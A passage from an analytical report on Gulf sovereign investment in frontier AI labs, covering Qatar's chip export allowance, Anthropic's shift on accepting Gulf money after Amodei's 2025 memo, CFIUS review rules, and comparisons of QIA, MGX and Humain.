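| July 2026 | UAE government and approved companies | no figure | Exemption from licences |
| November 2026 | Qai (Qatar) | up to 100,000 | US commitment to authorise exports through 2028 |
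| November 2026 | American-run data centres in Qatar | up to 200,000 | US commitment to authorise exports through 2028 |

Morningstar compares Qatar's 300,000 chips with the 35,000 that the UAE and Saudi Arabia each received in 2025. The comparison overstates Qatar's position, because two thirds of its chips are for American operators, whereas each allocation of 35,000 was for a single national company. Qai's share is nearly three times G42's 2025 approval, but it covers two more years, and G42 no longer needs a licence. Qatar has better access than it had in 2025 but less freedom than the UAE.

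Qatar may have permission to buy more chips than it can use. *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), an article by iFynx, a software company that works in the Gulf, notes that no confirmed orders had been reported under the country's agreement by early December 2026. Humain, by contrast, said on the day of the 2025 approvals that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to KFGO. That was about 17 times as many as it was then allowed.

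Cost is one reason for doubt. The Commerce Department valued the exports at "tens of billions of dollars". If that means at least $20 billion, each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment would cost at least $67,000. Qai's 100,000 chips would then cost at least $6.7 billion, which is about two thirds of what QIA invested worldwide in the first nine months of 2026.

Qai would also need data center space for the chips. A current Nvidia chip uses roughly 2 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 would need about 200 MW, twice the planned first phase at Drax. Using Qatar's full export ceiling would take about 600 MW, and most of that would depend on American companies deciding to build in Qatar. The Commerce Department did not name any companies that had decided to do so. Chips for Drax would not count toward the ceiling, which applies only to exports to Qatar.

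### The effect of the 2026 war

The clearest documented effect of the war with Iran on Gulf AI plans was to improve the UAE's access to chips. When the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement in July, it cited the UAE's "key role" during Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. The department also cited decades of cooperation, trade and Emirati investment in the United States, so the war was probably not decisive on its own.

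On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI still listed the data centre that G42 is building for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, UAE, as under construction. It projected that the site would reach 1 GW in early 2028.

The war would most likely affect Qatar's plans through the loss of gas income, though neither Qai nor Brookfield has blamed it for any delay. The Iranian strikes could also make American companies more reluctant to put 200,000 chips in Qatar. Drax, in England, does not carry that risk, but the partners had planned to invest outside Qatar from the start, so this isn't evidence that the war pushed the venture toward England.

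## Should frontier labs take money from Gulf states?

Anthropic reportedly refused Saudi money in 2024 and accepted Qatari money in 2025. In a leaked memo explaining the change, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the money would enrich "dictators" and could give investors some leverage over the company. The case for accepting Gulf money is strongest when the stake is small, carries no special rights and comes without a deal to build data centres in the region. As far as outsiders can tell, QIA's stake in Anthropic meets those conditions. Saudi Arabia's investment in xAI does not, because the Saudi investor also has a data centre partnership with the company.

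### Anthropic's position before 2025

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million, then collapsed in 2022. In March 2024 it was selling the shares to repay its customers. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers. The Block notes that CNBC relied on anonymous sources, one of whom said Anthropic's executives had cited national security. Anthropic's founders could reject buyers but did not run the sale, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*.

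The largest block of FTX's Anthropic shares went to ATIC Third International Investment Company, an affiliate of the Emirati sovereign wealth fund Mubadala. It agreed to pay $500 million, and about 20 other buyers took the rest, according to New Era's *Bankrupt FTX sells stake in hot AI start-up*. Anthropic received none of this money, because FTX was the seller, but its founders apparently allowed an Emirati state investor to buy shares after ruling out a Saudi one. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic initially ruled out money from the whole region on national security and moral grounds. The reports from 2024 support only the claim that it ruled out Saudi money.

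Later that year, Amodei argued in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, so that authoritarian states cannot overpower them and people living under those states suffer fewer abuses. The passage is about control of the technology and sets no rule on who may own shares in an AI company, though critics have since read it as if it did.

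### The July 2025 memo

Amodei's memo was a Slack message to staff that WIRED obtained. It named the UAE and Qatar as countries where Anthropic would seek investment, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. Two other reports quote more of the reasoning: Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, for TechRepublic, and Tangermann, in *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic*, for Futurism. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

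1. The Middle East has "easily $100B or more" to invest.
2. Without that capital, it is "substantially harder" for Anthropic to stay at the frontier.
3. Taking it would enrich dictators. This is "a real downside", but a company can hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.
4. Giving authoritarian governments key AI hardware is dangerous, whereas taking their money does not require Anthropic to build anything there.
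5. Anthropic should therefore seek investment that is "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial".

The second step looks weaker now than it did in July 2025. Anthropic raised $108 billion in its next three rounds, and Gulf funds probably supplied a small part of it. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, was discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars. The round reached $30 billion, so MGX would have supplied about 3% of it at most. Anthropic could probably have found the money elsewhere, though Amodei could not have known this when he wrote.

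The argument also depends on the premise that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. Someone who thinks another well-funded lab mainly speeds up a dangerous race would reject the conclusion even if all the money came from a democracy such as Norway.

Amodei saw a problem with the fifth step, because an investor with no contractual rights can still have soft power, or influence that comes from the hope of future money. He wrote that the implicit promise of investing in later rounds could make it "a bit harder to resist these things in the future". He also worried that Anthropic might find it difficult to get the largest investments without agreeing to some of the investors' other wishes. If so, Anthropic might not be able to raise the full $100 billion on "purely financial" terms.

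Amodei blamed the situation on a collective failure by the United States to prevent a "race to the bottom" in which companies gain an advantage by drawing closer to the Middle East. "We're now stuck with it as an individual company," he wrote. If only one of two competing labs takes Gulf money, it pulls ahead, but if both take it, neither gains on the other and both are exposed to the investor's wishes. Both labs might prefer a rule that bound them equally, but without one, each has a reason to accept the money.

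This reasoning explains why a lab might take money it would rather no lab took. But it sets no limit, because it would also justify building a data centre in the Gulf once a competitor had built one. Anthropic's limit depends entirely on Amodei's separate judgement that putting hardware in the Gulf is more dangerous than selling shares to Gulf investors.

### How an investor could gain influence

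Voting gives QIA almost no influence at Anthropic, where the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide who sits on the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. An outside investor seeking influence would have to persuade a handful of people, so personal relationships with the founders could matter more than the size of a stake.

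What QIA learns from the labs is harder to assess. Large investors in private companies often negotiate access to accounts and briefings, but the terms of QIA's purchases are not public. The law limits what a lab can share. Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the policy institute CEPA, distinguishes financial from technological participation, since a company may have an approved foreign shareholder and still be barred from giving it controlled technology. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) found internet records indicating that MGX and its founding partner G42 had set up their systems so that staff could use Claude, though being customers would not show them how Anthropic trains its models.

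The promise of money in future rounds probably mattered most in 2025. Mowshowitz reads the October 2026 filing as showing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The listing then added roughly $118 billion before fees, and Anthropic can now sell shares on the public market. It may well need new capital, because it has committed about $800 billion to computing power, more than three times the $131 billion and $118 billion combined. But since it can raise that capital from many investors, no single fund is essential. Qatar's promise of future money is also less credible while the war keeps its gas revenue low.

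Pressure over data centres and sales could be more effective, because here a Gulf state can offer more than cash. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* lists abundant energy, rapid construction and good connections to nearby markets among the country's attractions for American AI companies. According to Phenomenal World (2026), Gulf states that spent two decades financing American technology are now bringing parts of its infrastructure to the Gulf. Qatar has a specific reason to ask for help, since it can use most of its chip allowance only if American companies run data centres there.

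In his memo, Amodei ruled out data centres in the region but welcomed customers there. Tangermann quotes him calling such sales a "pure positive", provided that Anthropic enforces its acceptable use policy. Enforcement could be awkward, because if a Qatari ministry used Claude for surveillance that the policy forbids, Anthropic would have to cut off a customer whose government owns Anthropic shares and might buy more.

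### What US foreign investment review covers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can demand changes to a deal or refer it to the president, who can block it or order the investor to sell. CFIUS can review deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business. It can also review some smaller investments in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, as the Federal Register explains. The rules for smaller investments could apply to a frontier lab because of its technology or its users' data.

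For a minority stake in such a company, the rights attached to the shares decide the matter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Covered investment*, CFIUS can review the stake if the investor gets any of these:

- access to material technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone
- involvement in substantive decisions about the company's critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive data, other than by voting its shares

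A 1% stake with an observer's seat can therefore be subject to review when a much larger passive stake is not. For example, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions that are not covered investments*, a foreign company that buys 7% of a business's voting shares on the open market as a passive investment falls outside the rules.

Most filings are voluntary. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory declarations* requires a state-backed investor to file if it acquires a "substantial interest" in a sensitive business. *Substantial interest*, in the same code, sets the thresholds: the investor must acquire at least 25% of the votes, and a foreign state must hold at least 49% of the investor. Qatar owns all of QIA, but QIA holds far less than 25% of Anthropic. A separate filing requirement covers investments in companies with export-controlled technology. It has no minimum size, but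 for a minority stake it generally applies only if the investor gets one of the rights listed above.

If QIA's stake is as passive as Amodei said Gulf investment should be, CFIUS probably has no authority over it. Outsiders can't confirm this. CFIUS must by law keep filings confidential, including whether anyone has filed, so the lack of a public record of a QIA review is not evidence that none took place.

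The CFIUS rules also miss the kind of influence that worried Amodei, because they apply to the rights an investor acquires, and an investor can have soft power without any. For example, a chief executive might return a fund's calls because he hopes it will invest again, and CFIUS would not count that as a right.

The US government has become more receptive to Gulf funds since 2023, when officials feared that technology sent to the UAE might reach China. The Spokesman-Review's *Mideast wealth funds draw greater U.S. scrutiny over China ties* reported that CFIUS had asked several Gulf funds to open their internal books, and that the funds had balked. In February 2025, the Trump administration's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* welcomed passive investment from all foreigners and praised the "tremendous" sovereign wealth funds of some allies and partners. It promised faster reviews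 for favoured investors and looser restrictions for those who keep their distance from China. A pilot programme for frequent investors began that May, but CFIUS says the programme does not change its authority.

### How Qatar compares with Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia

QIA invests in everything from property to robots, while MGX was created to invest in AI. G42 and Mubadala launched MGX in 2024, and it is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. MGX co-led Anthropic's Series G, and *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts it among the main beneficiaries of the listing.

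Saudi Arabia's Humain put $3 billion into xAI's Series E, according to Verdict. Two months before the round closed, the companies had agreed to jointly develop more than 500 megawatts of data centre capacity and to deploy xAI's Grok models in Saudi Arabia.

| | QIA (Qatar) | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Humain (Saudi Arabia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main business | Investment of state reserves | AI investment | AI infrastructure and models |
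| Frontier labs | Anthropic, xAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | xAI |
| Size of a stake | Only the earlier Twitter investment is known | Hundreds of millions of dollars discussed for Anthropic's Series G | $3 billion in xAI |
| Related infrastructure | None reported with either lab | Partner in OpenAI's Stargate project | Data centre partnership with xAI |

Humain's stake in xAI is small, although Verdict calls Humain a "significant minority shareholder". SpaceX's takeover valued xAI at $250 billion in February 2026, so Humain's $3 billion stake was about 1.2% of the company and became about 0.24% of the merged business. If Humain has influence over xAI, it is more likely to come from the data centres and the Saudi market than from its votes.

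### Objections and replies

The human rights objection is strongest against Abu Dhabi. The Intercept notes that the UAE bans political parties and tortures dissidents, and that Freedom House scores it 18 out of 100 for freedom. It also cites a 2020 investigation in which Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group, linked Sheikh Tahnoon to a messaging app used for state surveillance. The surveillance evidence does not concern Qatar, but Qatar's ruler is also an unelected monarch, and Amodei himself has said the investment would enrich such rulers.

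One reply is that investing in the labs enriches Gulf states very little. Even if QIA had put $1 billion into Anthropic's Series F, its gain at the listing price would have been at most about 1% of the fund's estimated assets, which hardly changes what the Qatari state can do. The gain would make more difference in a year when the state has lost most of its gas income. Its size doesn't matter to anyone who thinks it wrong to go into business with an abusive government at all.

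Critics also accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. In May 2026 the company published a policy paper arguing that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. The paper did not mention Anthropic's Emirati shareholder. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the UAE resembles China in its use of AI surveillance. He thinks the investment suggests that Anthropic's arguments reflect "a cynical policy position" more than sincere concern for democracy.

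Amodei had expected this criticism, which he called a "comms headache" in his memo and blamed on commentators who understood the issues poorly. The memo also contains a better answer, that a company can consistently take a government's money while trying to keep advanced chips out of its hands. Tokson broadly agrees with Anthropic about restricting chip exports to China, so his complaint is about the company's motives. But the distinction between money and hardware does not explain the Saudi refusal of 2024. That decision concerned only shares, and Anthropic's executives reportedly justified it on national security grounds. Either Saudi Arabia posed a special risk or Anthropic changed its mind about what counts as a national security risk. The company declined to comment to The Intercept.

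Rostoum worries about dependence on global capital, which she warns in her article for CEPA could come to influence how AI companies are run, at the expense of government oversight. The owners of these companies matter to national defence because armed forces now use frontier models for intelligence and targeting, including in the war with Iran. The Intercept itself concedes, however, that the UAE's stake in Anthropic is probably small and its influence limited.

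Anthropic has also shown that it can withstand pressure. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted military use of its models, the company refused to drop limits on autonomous systems and mass surveillance. The Pentagon blacklisted it, and Anthropic sued. QIA has far less power over Anthropic than the American government does. But the Pentagon dispute was public and concerned a central principle, and soft power is more likely to work on smaller, unannounced decisions.

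The older worry that technology will leak to China through the Gulf applies more to chips and data centres than to shares, because an investor without access to technical information has little to pass on. Supporters also argue that the investments tie Gulf states to the American side of the competition with China. The Trump administration treats investment from partners as a source of American jobs and wealth, and offers easier access to investors that are independent of China. This defence depends on the alliance lasting, and a fund can keep its shares after its government changes its foreign policy.

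The best argument for accepting Gulf money is probably that competitors take it anyway. If Anthropic had refused, QIA would still have owned part of xAI, and MGX would still have owned parts of xAI and OpenAI. Refusal would have changed which labs the Gulf states backed without keeping them out of frontier AI. But it might have made Anthropic a more convincing advocate for a rule binding every lab, the remedy that follows from Amodei's own account of the problem.

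### Has a Gulf investor changed a lab's conduct?

There is no documented case of a Gulf investor changing a frontier lab's safety policy, products or public positions. The Intercept had good reason to report such a case but does not report one. Circuit's *Gulf funds build future influence in backing Elon Musk’s ventures* suggests only that large investments may bring influence later.

Humain's deal with xAI is the closest example of a Gulf investment helping to secure data centres. But the partnership came before the reported investment, and xAI had commercial reasons to want more computing power. The two sides may have negotiated the partnership and the investment together, in which case the money did help, but nothing published shows this.

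The best-documented change is Anthropic's reversal on Gulf money. The prospect of capital was enough to persuade Amodei before QIA had bought any shares. Later effects would be harder to detect, since a company can avoid offending an investor without leaving any record of it. Anthropic's 2026 policy paper does not mention the Gulf, which could be an example, but the omission could equally reflect the paper's subject, competition with China.
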